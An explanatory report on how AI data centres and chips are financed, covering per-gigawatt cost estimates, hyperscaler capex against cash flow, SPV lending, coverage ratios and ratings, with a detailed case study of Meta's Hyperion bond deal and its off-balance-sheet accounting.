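# How AI data centres and chips are financed, and why lenders look at the credit of the firms that rent them

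## How a data centre is paid for and what lenders check

An AI data centre is a building or campus full of specialised chips and the power, cooling and network equipment they need. AI companies use these sites to train models and answer users' requests. The industry measures a site's size by the electricity it can draw. Tens of megawatts once counted as large, but developers now plan campuses of a gigawatt (a thousand megawatts) or more. A campus of that size costs tens of billions of dollars before it earns anything.

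The firms that want this capacity differ a good deal in what they can afford. The hyperscalers are the cloud and internet companies that build at the greatest scale: Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (the parent of Google), Meta and, by most counts, Oracle. Frontier labs such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI train the most capable AI models. They are much younger, with fast-growing revenue but little history as borrowers. Neoclouds such as CoreWeave and Fluidstack mainly rent out AI computing capacity. Any of these firms can be a compute buyer, the firm that signs a long contract to rent chips or data-centre space and whose payments repay the debt.

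Hyperscalers used to fund data centres mostly from their profits. Lenders now provide a growing share of the money, and the borrower is often a company that owns one site or one batch of chips and whose only income is the rent. According to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *Financing the Data Center Boom* (2026), lenders ask "who is paying the rent, and how reliable is that cash flow?"

### What a gigawatt costs

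Columbia Business School economist Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) estimates in *Financing the AI Buildout*, a paper for the Brookings Institution, that a one-gigawatt AI campus costs about $41 billion. The estimate is scaled up from a 200-megawatt campus, which needs $2.2 billion for the building, $0.4 billion for extra power infrastructure and $5.6 billion for computing equipment. The equipment for the smaller campus consists of about 1,170 racks of Nvidia chips, at about $4 million a rack, and the gear that connects them.

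The research organisation Epoch AI modelled the cost of a one-gigawatt site. It estimated the purchase price of each part and converted it into a yearly charge, the level payment that would recover the money, with a return on it, over the part's working life. The yearly charge is 24 cents per dollar spent on servers and networks, and 13 cents per dollar spent on buildings, which last longer. *图解｜建造并运营一座数据中心有多“烧钱”？* (2026), a chart on the Chinese financial site 金融界, gives Epoch AI's results as nearly $38 billion upfront, or yearly charges of $5.02 billion for servers, $1.17 billion for networks, $1.39 billion for the building, $20 million for utility works and $13 million for land. Dividing the yearly charges by the two rates gives a rough split of the purchase price.

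| Part of a 1 GW site | Van Nieuwerburgh | Epoch AI (derived from yearly charges) |
|---|---|---|
| Land | no separate figure | $0.1–0.2 billion |
| Building, with cooling and electrical plant | $11 billion | about $11 billion |
| Substations and grid connection | $2 billion | about $0.15 billion |
| Chips, servers and networks | $28 billion | about $26 billion |
| Total | about $41 billion | nearly $38 billion |

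Van Nieuwerburgh's total is for a gigawatt measured at the meter, of which about 833 megawatts reaches the computers and the rest goes to cooling and other loads. Epoch AI's total is for a full gigawatt of computers, and on that basis Van Nieuwerburgh's figure would be nearer $49 billion. Epoch AI also assumes that the site takes all its power from the existing grid, which probably explains much of the gap between their power costs. A developer who installs gas turbines on the site would spend more.

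The cost also depends on the choice of chip. In October 2026 the broker Bernstein estimated $34.6 billion to $39.5 billion per gigawatt, with Nvidia's Vera Rubin generation at the top of the range, according to 财联社's *海外研选* (2026). Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports that Foxconn, which assembles such systems, put the cost for Vera Rubin at up to $47 billion. That figure includes $32 billion for 3,557 racks at about $9.1 million each. A range of $35 billion to $50 billion roughly covers the recent estimates. Cleary Gottlieb's estimate for a site with its servers, $21 million to $31 million per megawatt (or $21 billion to $31 billion per gigawatt), looks low by comparison.

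In all of these estimates, roughly two-thirds of the money goes into computing equipment, the part of the site that ages fastest. On Epoch AI's main assumptions, the site costs about $8.5 billion a year to own and run. That figure rises to about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts only three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven. Running costs are only about $0.9 billion a year, most of it for electricity. Close to nine-tenths of the yearly cost therefore goes to recovering money spent at the start, so a builder who can borrow cheaply has an advantage that a lower electricity bill could hardly match.

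### Why the builders need outside money

Capital expenditure, or capex, is what a firm spends on long-lived assets. Operating cash flow is the cash its business brings in after running costs. For years the hyperscalers' operating cash flow comfortably exceeded their capex. Van Nieuwerburgh reports that the five firms together spent about $97 billion on capex in 2020 and over $400 billion in 2025. Forecasts for 2026 exceed $800 billion, which would be more than the group's combined operating cash flow for the first time.

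In early December 2026 the data firm S&P Global Market Intelligence reported that analysts expected the five to spend $5.8 trillion between 2026 and 2030, up from $5.3 trillion in August, according to 智通财经's *5.8万亿美元砸向AI！五大云厂商资本开支将耗尽经营现金流，2028年净债务预测翻倍* (2026). After the autumn results, analysts raised their capex forecasts for the fiscal years 2026 to 2028 by $189 billion, but their operating cash flow forecasts by only $102 billion. On these forecasts, capex will use up all of the group's operating cash flow in those three years, before any dividends or share buybacks. The rating agency S&P Global Ratings, which counts SpaceX as a sixth hyperscaler, expected the group's cash flow after capex to be negative in 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by 2029, according to 界面新闻's *标普：超大规模云服务商AI基础设施投资2027年将超1.3万亿美元* (2026).

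The size of the shortfall depends on which firms and years a forecaster includes. Saxena (2026) reports in *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* that Arete Research, a London equity research firm, projected a gap of $600 billion for the largest cloud companies. Morgan Stanley forecast $2.9 trillion of spending on data centres worldwide through 2028, and Cleary Gottlieb reports that $1.5 trillion of this would have to come from sources other than hyperscalers' own cash. These forecasts are based on plans that firms can cut, but a hyperscaler that wanted to stay within its cash flow would have to build less than it now says it will.

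The labs' position is more extreme. In November 2025 Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, as Epoch AI noted in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). The plan equals more than five years of revenue at that rate, which is too much for any firm to pay out of its revenue alone.

A company short of cash can sell new shares or borrow. Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026), in *Financing the AI boom*, a bulletin of the Bank for International Settlements, gave reasons why companies would choose to borrow. AI share prices are volatile, large share sales are possible only for short periods, and new shares dilute the existing owners to fund assets that pay back slowly. Debt also lets a firm spread the cost of a building over the years in which it earns money, a reason that applies much better to buildings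 than to chips. According to the March 2026 draft of Van Nieuwerburgh's paper, Morgan Stanley expected the debt provided by outsiders through 2028 to include about $800 billion from private credit (investment funds and insurers that lend outside the banks and the public bond market), about $200 billion from corporate debt and about $150 billion from securitised products.

### Equity, debt and the company with one asset

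Every site needs some equity, which is money the owners put in with no promise of repayment. The owners receive whatever cash remains after all other claims are paid, and they take the first losses if the project loses value. Debt is a loan with a fixed claim to interest and principal. A lender earns nothing extra if the site does very well, so lenders focus on how likely the payments are to stop and how much of their money they would then recover.

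A lender can lend to a whole company or to a single project. Someone who buys an ordinary Meta bond has a claim on Meta as a whole, so if one of its data centres stood empty, advertising revenue would still pay the interest. In project lending, the borrower is a special purpose vehicle (SPV), a company that its sponsors create for one transaction. The SPV owns the asset, owes the debt and collects the rent. If it defaults, the lenders can take what it owns, but they have little or no claim on the sponsors' other property. Lawyers call such a loan non-recourse or limited-recourse. The structure should also keep the SPV out of bankruptcy if its developer goes bankrupt over some other venture. Epoch AI adds that when the lease, the equipment and the debt are all in one company, investors know exactly which payments back their loan, and a guarantor can fix in advance when its support begins and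 the most it can owe.

Typically, the developer finds land, permits and a power connection and signs a tenant before the main construction starts. The SPV's owners put in equity, and lenders pay out the rest in stages as the work proceeds. The tenant usually begins to pay rent when it takes over finished space. The rent covers running costs first, then interest and principal, and the owners take what is left. Hyperscalers often sign triple-net leases, under which the tenant pays property taxes, insurance and maintenance on top of the rent. This suits lenders because little of the rent then goes to running costs before the debt is paid.

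The loan that pays for construction is usually short-term. *Hyperscaler Data Centers* (Messina, Moniri and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the law firm Skadden, describes construction loans of three to five years, which the developer replaces with long-term debt once the site is running. The replacement may be a syndicated loan, a private sale of long-dated notes to insurers, or a securitisation, in which investors buy bonds backed by the rent from one or more finished sites. It normally costs less than the construction loan because there is no longer a risk that the building won't be finished.

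Some developers borrow a second time through a holding company that owns several SPVs, which adds more debt to the same buildings. The holding company's lenders take more risk than each project's own lenders, because their only collateral is the shares in the SPVs and they are paid only after the project lenders.

Hyperscalers use a variant of the SPV that can keep debt off their balance sheets. A guide by the law firm White & Case, *Debt markets evolve as data center boom builds*, describes joint ventures in which a private credit firm takes the majority stake and the hyperscaler a minority. The joint venture owns an SPV, which owns the data centre and rents it to the hyperscaler. Because the hyperscaler does not control the joint venture, it need not report the SPV's debt as its own. Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana is the best-known case. Hyperscalers still owe the rent, and the March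 draft of Van Nieuwerburgh's paper cites an estimate by the rating agency Moody's that their lease commitments total about $970 billion, $660 billion of it off their balance sheets.

### What a lender checks

Messina and colleagues put the tenant's creditworthiness first in their list of what lenders to AI data centres examine, followed by the quality of the rent, the risks in the lease, the developer's record and the construction contracts. These lenders also read the appraisal of the land and building, which is where an ordinary property lender begins. Putting the tenant first makes sense for a building with one occupant. The owner of an office block with forty tenants can lose three and still pay its lenders, but a campus that a developer has built for a single AI company is left empty if that company defaults.

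Credit here means a tenant's ability to keep paying through a bad year, and a fast-growing firm may have less of it than its revenue suggests. According to Epoch AI, lenders have little evidence of how Anthropic would cope with a change in technology, competition or regulation, and would ordinarily ask for a higher return for that uncertainty. The March draft of Van Nieuwerburgh's paper noted that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had a public credit rating at the time, and argued that neither could support large infrastructure financing alone. It described the labs as obtaining capacity through hyperscalers and, in effect, renting the hyperscalers' credit as well.

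The value of the tenant's credit to the SPV depends on the lease. If a tenant with excellent credit can leave after four years, the lender can rely on its rent for only four years of debt payments, and then depends on the next tenant. Lenders therefore want a lease at least as long as the loan. They also check whether the tenant can terminate early, what it would have to pay to do so, and whether it can stop paying rent if the building is late or the power fails too often. Tenants want shorter leases that are easier to leave, because they do not know what chips or how much space they will need in ten years. Cleary Gottlieb reports that hyperscalers once dictated these terms, but that developers with power ready to use have since won more balanced ones. Where a tenant insists on a short lease, a residual value guarantee can restore part of the lender's protection. The guarantor promises that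 the asset will be worth at least a stated sum when the lease ends or fails, and pays any shortfall.

A data centre usually earns no rent until the building is ready, while interest on the loan keeps accruing. A delay can also lose the project its tenant if the lease lets the tenant withdraw after a certain date, and a guarantee that takes effect only when the lease begins doesn't protect a lender whose site never opens. So lenders ask for a building contract with a guaranteed maximum price, a report from an independent technical consultant, and proof of a power supply. Permits can also stall a project. In July 2026, New York State began a pause of up to a year on environmental permits for hyperscale data centres. Even when the site is finished, the construction lender gets its money back only if somebody refinances it. Moody's has drawn attention to construction setbacks and to the data-centre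 loans that fall due between 2027 and 2029, according to EconoTimes' *Asset Managers Emphasize Long Leases as AI Data-Center Credit Risks Draw Scrutiny* (2026).

Lenders decide how much to lend using the debt service coverage ratio, which is the cash available in a year divided by the interest and principal due that year. At a ratio of 1.0, all the cash goes to the lenders, and any shortfall causes a missed payment. At 1.25 the cash can fall by 20 per cent before that happens, and at 1.6 it can fall by 37.5 per cent. Loan contracts often set a minimum ratio and stop payments to the owners if the ratio falls below it, so that any cash left after debt payments stays in the SPV. A lender who doubts the tenant's credit asks for a higher ratio, which means a smaller loan for a given rent.

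The coverage ratio protects lenders if a site earns a bit less than planned. But if the only tenant stops paying altogether, the ratio falls to zero whether it began at 1.25 or 1.6, and lenders are left with the reserve account, any guarantee and the collateral. A higher starting ratio still helps indirectly, because the loan was smaller and the sale of the asset has less debt to cover.

The value of the collateral is the most disputed of the things lenders check. If the tenant defaults, the lenders can take over the site and let or sell it. Fu, Tipping and Boyer (2026), in *Debt options proliferate as lenders back data centres*, found bankers and lawyers fairly relaxed about buildings. A finished campus already has its power, water and permits, and a director at the German bank NORD/LB told them that where power is scarce other tenants quickly take up empty space. Chips are riskier collateral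 because they have shorter lives. Cleary Gottlieb puts the average at about seven years and notes that some people expect as little as three, so lenders to chip owners want their principal back within a few years. A developer can avoid this problem by supplying only a "powered shell", the building and its electricity, and leaving the tenant to bring the machines.

A data centre is easier to re-let if one tenant fails while others are still short of space. But an AI company seems most likely to stop paying when demand for AI computing has dropped, when other tenants would be scarce and used chips cheap. Van Nieuwerburgh adds that hyperscalers own part of their capacity and, in a slump, might well move back into their own buildings and drop the leased ones. The default would then coincide with a fall in the collateral's value. However, an analyst at Moody's told Fu and colleagues that developers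 are building very little without a tenant in place, and that today's tenants have stronger finances than telecom companies had before the crash of the early 2000s. This is a reason to expect fewer defaults among hyperscalers, though not much reason to expect fewer among younger firms, and it would not make an empty building worth more.

Lenders leave some margin for such errors by lending less than the asset is worth. In data-centre securitisations, the debt is often 65 to 70 per cent of the property's value. The law firm ArentFox Schiff calls this margin thin in *An Introduction to US Data Center Financing Structures for AI Infrastructure Development*. In the March draft, Van Nieuwerburgh puts the likely range for buildings and power infrastructure more broadly at 70 to 80 per cent.

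### Ratings and the price of a loan

Few investors make all of these checks themselves. Many rely at least partly on a credit rating, an agency's grade of how likely a borrower is to repay. S&P and Fitch grades run from AAA through AA, A, BBB, BB and B to CCC and below, with D for a borrower in default. A plus or minus marks the steps within most grades. BBB- is the lowest investment-grade rating, and BB+, one step down, is the highest high-yield, or "junk", rating. Moody's labels the steps differently, with Baa3 as its lowest investment-grade rating and Ba1 as its highest high-yield rating.

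The main difference between a BBB- and a BB+ rating is who may buy the debt, since the borrower's finances differ little. US insurance regulators require life insurers to hold more capital against a bond as its rating falls. The requirement rises steeply below investment grade, so a junk bond has to pay much more to be worth buying. State rules also limit how much of its assets an insurer may keep in such bonds. Many of the mandates that pension fund trustees give to their fund managers also restrict or forbid junk debt. When an agency downgrades a bond to junk, some holders have to sell it regardless of what they think of the borrower.

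This might not matter much for a loan of a few hundred million dollars, since specialist funds readily buy junk debt. But an AI campus needs billions, often for fifteen or twenty years, and insurers and pension funds are the investors with that much long-term money. An analyst at Moody's told Fu and colleagues that these investors often look for debt rated in the single-A range, well above the minimum. In *Structured Finance Is Playing a Key Role*, Coulton, Messina and colleagues (2026) describe long-dated notes sold privately to insurers as an attractive source of permanent money for data centres. They add that these notes typically carry a rating, though one isn't required.

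Since one tenant supplies all of an SPV's income, a rating agency will seldom rate the SPV's debt above that tenant unless a stronger firm guarantees the rent. The rating of the tenant or guarantor therefore largely determines which investors will consider the debt.

The rating also affects the price. Lenders quote it as a spread, the interest a borrower pays above a reference rate such as the yield on US Treasury bonds, in percentage points or in basis points (hundredths of a point). A rough formula shows what goes into it:

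yearly spread ≈ yearly probability of default × share of the loan lost in a default + a premium for risk

The product on the right is the lender's average loss. Suppose a lender expects 4 borrowers in 100 to default each year and expects to lose half the money lent to each. Its average loss is 4% × 50% = 2 per cent a year, so it must charge two percentage points above the safe rate to match the return on Treasuries. For a borrower with a default probability of 0.2 per cent and a loss of 40 per cent, the same calculation gives 0.08 points. (These figures are invented for illustration.) In practice, strong borrowers pay more than the average loss, and the difference is the premium. It compensates the lender for uncertainty in the estimates, for the tendency of defaults to cluster in bad times, and for holding debt that may be hard to sell.

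The premium depends on the lender as well as the borrower. White & Case says private credit typically costs 150 to 200 basis points more than bank construction loans, which borrowers accept in return for size, speed and flexibility. Fu and colleagues found that some private lenders charged less than banks, partly because they gave more weight to a top-rated tenant on a long lease. The spread is therefore an imperfect measure of the tenant's credit, and comparing two deals requires allowing for who lent, for how long and at what stage of construction.

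Evidence from the wider market suggests that lenders may not always distinguish finely between borrowers. Aldasoro and colleagues found that spreads averaged 6.2 percentage points on private credit loans to AI-related companies and 6.1 on loans to other companies. The difference was insignificant, even after they allowed for the size and terms of the loans. Share prices at the time implied extraordinary growth for the AI sector, so they argued that either lenders were underestimating the risk or shareholders were expecting too much. Their sample covers companies in AI, big data and cloud technology, with an average loan of $169 million, so the findings apply only loosely to a multibillion-dollar SPV with a hyperscaler as its tenant.

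### How the tenant's credit changes the size of the loan

A simple example puts the coverage ratio and the interest rate together. The numbers are illustrative and describe no actual deal. A site will have $1 billion a year available for debt service over 15 years, and the SPV must repay the whole loan in equal yearly payments by the end of that time. The largest loan it can carry is

debt = (yearly cash ÷ coverage ratio) × [1 − (1 + i)^−n] ÷ i

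where i is the interest rate and n the number of years. The first bracket is the most the lenders will let the SPV pay them each year. The rest converts a stream of yearly payments into a sum today.

| | Strong tenant | Weak tenant |
|---|---|---|
| Cash available each year | $1.0 billion | $1.0 billion |
| Coverage ratio the lender requires | 1.25 | 1.6 |
| Yearly payment to lenders | $0.80 billion | $0.625 billion |
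| Interest rate | 6% | 9% |
| Value today of $1 a year for 15 years | $9.71 | $8.06 |
| Debt the site supports | about $7.8 billion | about $5.0 billion |
| Equity needed if the site costs $10 billion | about $2.2 billion | about $5.0 billion |

The building and the promised rent are the same in both columns, but the owners must put in more than twice as much equity with the weak tenant. Raising the coverage ratio from 1.25 to 1.6 would alone cut the loan to about $6.1 billion, and raising the interest rate from 6 to 9 per cent would alone cut it to about $6.4 billion. In this example, the stricter coverage requirement therefore reduces the loan somewhat more than the higher interest rate does.

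Owners also earn a lower return on the larger stake they put in with the weak tenant. With the strong tenant, they have $0.2 billion a year left after debt service, about 9 per cent of their investment. With the weak one, they have $0.375 billion, about 7.6 per cent, from a less reliable payer. To bring the yield back to 9 per cent, the site would need about 8 per cent more cash each year. That would have to come from higher rent, so a compute buyer with weak credit pays more even when somebody else does the borrowing.

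The length of the lease has an effect of similar size on the debt. If the strong tenant signed for ten years and the lenders wanted full repayment in that time, the debt would fall from $7.8 billion to about $5.9 billion. On a five-year lease, a more natural length for chips, it would be about $3.4 billion.

A developer with a weak tenant can accept the terms in the right-hand column and raise more equity, or it can look for a backstop, which is a stronger firm's promise to cover some or all of the payments if the tenant fails to make them. If lenders treated that promise as equal to a lease signed by the strong tenant, this site could carry about $2.7 billion more debt, and the guarantor would pay nothing on the day it signed. Lenders will add less debt than that if the promise has gaps. ArentFox Schiff says investors ask whether a backstop is unconditional and whether it survives a construction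 delay or the tenant's default.

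## Meta's bonds and the Hyperion data centre

Meta's credit supports two bond sales from October 2025, but only one appears as debt in its accounts. On 30 October Meta sold $30 billion of bonds in its own name. Two weeks earlier, an SPV called Beignet Investor had sold $27.3 billion of bonds to finance Hyperion, a data-centre campus in Louisiana that Meta will rent. Funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital own the SPV.

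S&P Global Ratings' *Understanding Our 'A+' Rating For Meta & Blue Owl Data Center Megaproject* (2025) gives the campus's capacity as 2.064 gigawatts. When Meta (2025) announced the venture, it estimated that the buildings and the long-lived power, cooling and network equipment would cost about $27 billion to develop. That is about $13 billion per gigawatt, in line with Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate for the same parts of a site. The $27 billion excludes the chips, so the bonds pay only for the long-lived parts of the campus.

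### The two bond sales

Meta's own $30 billion bond sale was the biggest corporate offering of the year, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Sells $30 Billion of Bonds as AI Frenzy Fuels Record Orders* (2025). FI Desk's *Origination* reports that Moody's rated Meta Aa3 and S&P rated it AA-, and that investors placed $125 billion of orders. The bonds had maturities of five to 40 years. Stocktwits' *Meta Offering Breaks Record With $125 Billion Orders* reports that the banks first offered the 40-year bonds at a spread of about 1.4 percentage points over Treasuries. The final spread was probably lower, because orders were about four times the amount on sale.

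Beignet sold its bonds privately to a small group of investors. MTS's *Hyperion SPV ($27.3B), Annotated* (2026), a compilation of filings, rating reports and press coverage, gives the interest rate as 6.581 per cent, or 2.25 percentage points above Treasuries, and cites a Morgan Stanley banker who put the number of investors in the low double digits. The largest investor, the bond manager Pimco, took about $18 billion, according to The Real Deal's *Pimco rakes in $2B windfall on Meta’s data center debt* (2025). The asset manager BlackRock bought more than $3 billion, according to Fortune (2025). The bonds are 144A bonds, which issuers need not register with the US securities regulator. Bisnow's *A Quiet Corner Of Private Credit Has Fueled Billions* explains that only institutions with at least $100 million in securities may buy them.

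| | Meta's own bonds | Beignet Investor's bonds |
|---|---|---|
| Date of sale | 30 October 2025 | 16 October 2025 |
| Amount | $30 billion | $27.3 billion |
| Final repayment | six dates, 5 to 40 years away | May 2049 |
| Repayment of principal | all at maturity | in instalments |
| Rating | Aa3 (Moody's), AA- (S&P) | A+ (S&P only) |
| Spread over Treasuries | about 1.4 points in first talks, 40-year part | 2.25 points |
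| Main buyers | the public bond market | Pimco, BlackRock and a few others |

### Who owns the campus and who paid for it

A joint venture owns the campus. Blue Owl's funds hold 80 per cent of the venture and Meta holds 20 per cent. The funds hold their stake through a holding company, Beignet Investor, so Beignet's bondholders have lent to a part-owner of the venture rather than to the venture itself.

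Blue Owl's funds put about $2.5 billion of equity into Beignet, according to a guide to AI debt in Insurance Journal. That is about 8 per cent of the money Beignet raised, far less than the 30 to 35 per cent that owners usually leave in a data-centre securitisation. Meta announced that Blue Owl's funds had paid the venture about $7 billion in cash, but part of that came from the bonds. Meta had contributed land and half-finished construction to the venture and received about $3 billion from it in return.

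Global Finance's *The New Power Of Private Credit* puts Blue Owl's 80 per cent share of the construction cost at $23 billion and Meta's share at $5.76 billion. Beignet therefore raised nearly $7 billion more than its share of that cost. The bonds cost about $1.8 billion a year in interest, and Meta pays no rent until 1 June 2029, according to highyieldharry's *Credit's role in the AI Buildout*. Interest until then totals about $6.5 billion, which probably explains most of the extra borrowing.

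Meta has a separate lease for each property on the campus, and MTS counts eleven, one per building. Each lease runs for four years, and Meta can renew it for up to 20 years in total. In its first-quarter 2026 report, Meta (2026) values the rent for the first four years at $12.31 billion, or about $3.1 billion a year.

Repaying $27.3 billion at 6.581 per cent in equal instalments over 20 years would take about $2.5 billion a year. The rent would cover those payments about 1.23 times. MTS, citing a reconstruction of S&P's report, gives a debt service coverage ratio of only 1.12. The ratios may differ because the repayments are not equal, or because some of the rent goes elsewhere, for instance to Meta as part-owner. Lenders would have been unlikely to accept either ratio from a weaker tenant.

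Meta has also taken on most of the construction risk. According to *Study*, a blog post on the deal by findvalue23, Meta must pay for cost overruns beyond 105 per cent of the budget and owes the full rent even if the buildings are late, although it then earns credits that the venture refunds over time. The Information reported that S&P's analysts considered the project itself fairly risky but gave it an A+ because of Meta's support. That rating is one notch below Meta's own.

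### If Meta leaves in 2033

The bonds run until 2049, but Meta has promised rent only until 2033. To close the gap, Meta gave the venture a residual value guarantee for the first 16 years of operations. If Meta ends a lease or declines to renew it, and certain other conditions hold, it must pay any shortfall between the property's fair value at that time and a threshold fixed in the contract. The thresholds total about $28 billion at first and fall over time.

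On level repayments, Beignet would still owe about $24 billion after four years of rent. Suppose the threshold by then has fallen to $25 billion and Meta gives up the whole campus. (The threshold and the values below are invented for illustration.)

| Fair value of the campus in 2033 | Payment from Meta | What the venture then holds |
|---|---|---|
| $30 billion | nothing | an empty campus worth $30 billion |
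| $15 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion in cash and a campus worth $15 billion |
| $5 billion | $20 billion | $20 billion in cash and a campus worth $5 billion |

In each case the venture's assets are worth at least as much as its debt, so bondholders can expect full repayment. Part of the money has to come from selling or re-letting the campus, and Meta pays a larger share in cash when the market for data centres is worse.

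The guarantee works only if the threshold stays above the outstanding debt. MTS reports that it does at every measurement date, citing Michael Cembalest of JPMorgan, but the schedule is in an offering document that only qualified buyers may read. The guarantee also depends on a valuation, so if valuers put the empty campus at $15 billion and the best offer is $11 billion, Meta's payment does not cover the $4 billion difference.

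The lease and the guarantee leave bondholders few gaps in protection. Meta can end the lease after four, eight, twelve or sixteen years, and the guarantee applies each time. If it renews after year 16, it owes rent until mid-2049, when the last of the bonds falls due. Bondholders' largest remaining risk is that Meta becomes unable to pay, because it could then cover neither the rent nor the guarantee.

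The guarantee set off a bidding war among lenders for the deal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025).

### What Meta paid for the structure

Beignet is the borrower, but Meta covers the interest through its rent. findvalue23 compares the 6.58 per cent on Beignet's bonds with the 5.44 per cent that investors were earning on Meta's own bonds due in 2053. The gap of 1.14 points comes to about $310 million in the first year. findvalue23 estimates the extra cost over the life of the bonds at $6.5 billion, but that assumes the whole $27 billion stays outstanding to the end. With level repayments from 2029, the same gap would cost about $5 billion, before discounting later payments.

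Comparing spreads gives a somewhat smaller premium of at least 0.85 points (2.25 less 1.4). Neither comparison is exact. Beignet's bonds repay principal along the way, so investors get their money back sooner than with a 2053 or 40-year bond, which should have lowered the borrower's cost. But if Meta had sold another $27 billion of its own bonds in the same month, its borrowing costs would probably have risen.

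Little of the premium seems to be payment for extra credit risk, since the rating was only one notch below Meta's. Within about a week, Beignet's bonds traded above 110 cents on the dollar, a paper profit of roughly $2 billion according to The Real Deal. At 110 cents, and again assuming level repayments, the bonds yield about 5.6 per cent, only slightly more than Meta's own. IFR's column *Hyperion irony* (2026) concluded that Meta had paid above its curve, meaning more than its other bonds implied. Investors could demand a higher yield because Meta had asked a few of them to commit a record sum to a structure none of them had seen before.

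Meta also gave up most of the campus's long-term value. The rent should have repaid the bonds by 2049, and 80 per cent of the site's value at that point will belong to Blue Owl's funds.

### Why the debt is not in Meta's accounts

A company that consolidates another entity adds that entity's assets and debts to its own accounts. Under US rules, the main test for a venture like Hyperion's is who has the power to direct the activities that most affect the venture's economic performance. Meta's 20 per cent stake helps it argue that it lacks this power but does not settle the question, because Meta also manages the construction and property and rents the whole campus.

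Meta says the decisions with the most effect are those about remarketing the campus, which means negotiating with future tenants and selling buildings. Meta does not control those decisions, so it does not consolidate the venture. This reasoning gives great weight to decisions that nobody will have to make if Meta stays for 20 years.

Meta's auditor, EY, accepted the conclusion but listed it as a critical audit matter, a label for judgements that auditors found particularly hard to check. According to the IFR column, EY called this judgement "especially challenging".

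The short lease limits how much rent Meta records as a liability. Once a lease begins, the tenant records a liability for the rent it owes over the lease term. IFR's *Moody's opinion threatens to derail off-balance-sheet data centre deals* (2026) explains that renewal periods count only when the tenant is "reasonably certain" to renew, and that a residual value guarantee counts only when a payment is "probable". Meta will therefore record up to four years of rent in 2029, at most $12.31 billion. At the same yearly rent, 20 years would cost about $62 billion. Meta has recorded nothing for the guarantee because it considers a payment improbable.

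For Meta to think both that it may well leave the campus and that it will probably pay nothing under the guarantee, it must expect the campus to keep its value after being abandoned.

Meta discloses the obligations in the notes to its accounts. It puts its maximum exposure to loss on the venture at $45.99 billion as of March 2026.

| Part of the maximum exposure | Amount |
|---|---|
| Meta's stake in the venture | $2.37 billion |
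| Rent for the first four years | $12.31 billion |
| Maximum payments under the guarantee | about $28 billion |
| Construction money still to come (the remainder) | about $3.3 billion |

Meta's maximum exposure to this one campus was equal to nearly four-fifths of the $58.75 billion of long-term debt it reported on the same date. The worst case is somewhat smaller than the total exposure because the guarantee will have shrunk by the time Meta has paid four years of rent.

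### How the rating agencies treat it

Meta consulted Moody's and S&P before the deal, and both said its rating would not change for now, according to TipRanks. Their views have since diverged. S&P, which Beignet hired to assess the bonds, accepts that Meta's options to leave justify keeping the venture's debt separate from Meta's. According to MTS, it counts eight years of rent in Meta's debt, twice what Meta has promised. It adds nothing for the guarantee, because an outside appraisal valued the campus well above the threshold, but S&P has said it could change this.

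Moody's published a more critical opinion on 23 February 2026. David Gonzales, one of the analysts who wrote it, told IFR that the accounting was "not in line with the expected economics of this transaction". Moody's warned that it could add such obligations to a company's debt when it sets ratings, however the company accounts for them. IFR did not expect this to threaten Meta's rating soon.

S&P relies on the guarantee when it rates Beignet's bonds but ignores it when it measures Meta's debt. This is partly reasonable, because a bond rating has to allow for bad outcomes, while a debt measure usually reflects the likely outcome. However, the appraisal assumes a market where AI companies compete for space, and a slump that led Meta to leave would also increase what it owed under the guarantee.

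### Whether the debt is really Meta's

Critics say the debt is Meta's in all but name. The IFR column questioned how the obligation could be off Meta's balance sheet when the company was so clearly at risk. It also warned other companies against copying the deal, since another auditor could judge a similar one differently. Officials at the Bank for International Settlements have described such arrangements as "shadow borrowing", according to Insurance Journal's *AI Hyperscalers’ Shadow Borrowing Bolsters Private Credit Risks* (2026).

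Meta's main argument is flexibility. It does not know how much computing space it will need in the 2030s, and it can leave at any of four dates. Its payment under the guarantee is capped, and it discloses the maximum loss in its accounts.

Meta's right to leave gives it little protection against a fall in the campus's value. If Meta had borrowed the $27 billion itself and no longer wanted the campus in 2033, it could sell the site, repay its lenders and bear the loss. If it leaves under the current arrangement, the guarantee makes it bear much the same loss. The cap on the guarantee doesn't help much, because it starts slightly above the amount of the debt. Meta also keeps only a fifth of any gain, whereas it would have kept all of it as sole owner. However, Meta doesn't have to find a buyer, and because the guarantee is calculated property by property, it may be able to give up some buildings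 and keep others.

The critics are therefore largely right about the economics. The defence based on disclosure is stronger, since anyone who reads the notes to Meta's accounts can add the $46 billion to its debts. Meta could also have carried the loan on its own balance sheet. In March 2026 it held about $81 billion in cash and marketable securities, and its operations had generated $32 billion in cash in three months. The accounting would matter more at a company with weaker finances, where an extra $27 billion of debt could change the credit rating.

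### The 2026 deals and the price of Hyperion's bonds

In July 2026 Meta repeated the structure with BlackRock for a one-gigawatt campus in El Paso, Texas. Meta (2026) put the cost at about $14 billion, with $12.5 billion of debt. BlackRock's funds own 80 per cent and Meta 20 per cent. The SPV is called Sopaipilla Investor. The leases run for four years with four options to renew, and the guarantee starts at about $13 billion.

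An S&P analyst called the deal almost a copy of the first, according to *AI烧钱开始涨价*, an article by 赵 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. S&P's report on El Paso identified two gaps in the bondholders' protection: bondholders have no direct claim on the physical assets, and Meta can end the lease without penalty if a serious accident delays the project by more than 18 months.

S&P again gave the bonds an A+, and Fitch and KBRA rated them AA-, level with Meta. The bonds nevertheless paid 7.534 per cent, or 2.875 points above Treasuries, according to Advisor Perspectives' *BlackRock Dodges AI Bond-Trading Flop After Offering Junk Yields* (2026). That spread was 0.625 points wider than Hyperion's, which adds about $78 million a year in interest on a loan of this size. Investors ordered about $20 billion, only 1.6 times the amount on offer, as 金融界's *140亿美元落地得州数据中心园区* (2026) reported. The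 terms may have been slightly generous to investors, since the spread narrowed to about 2.6 points when trading began.

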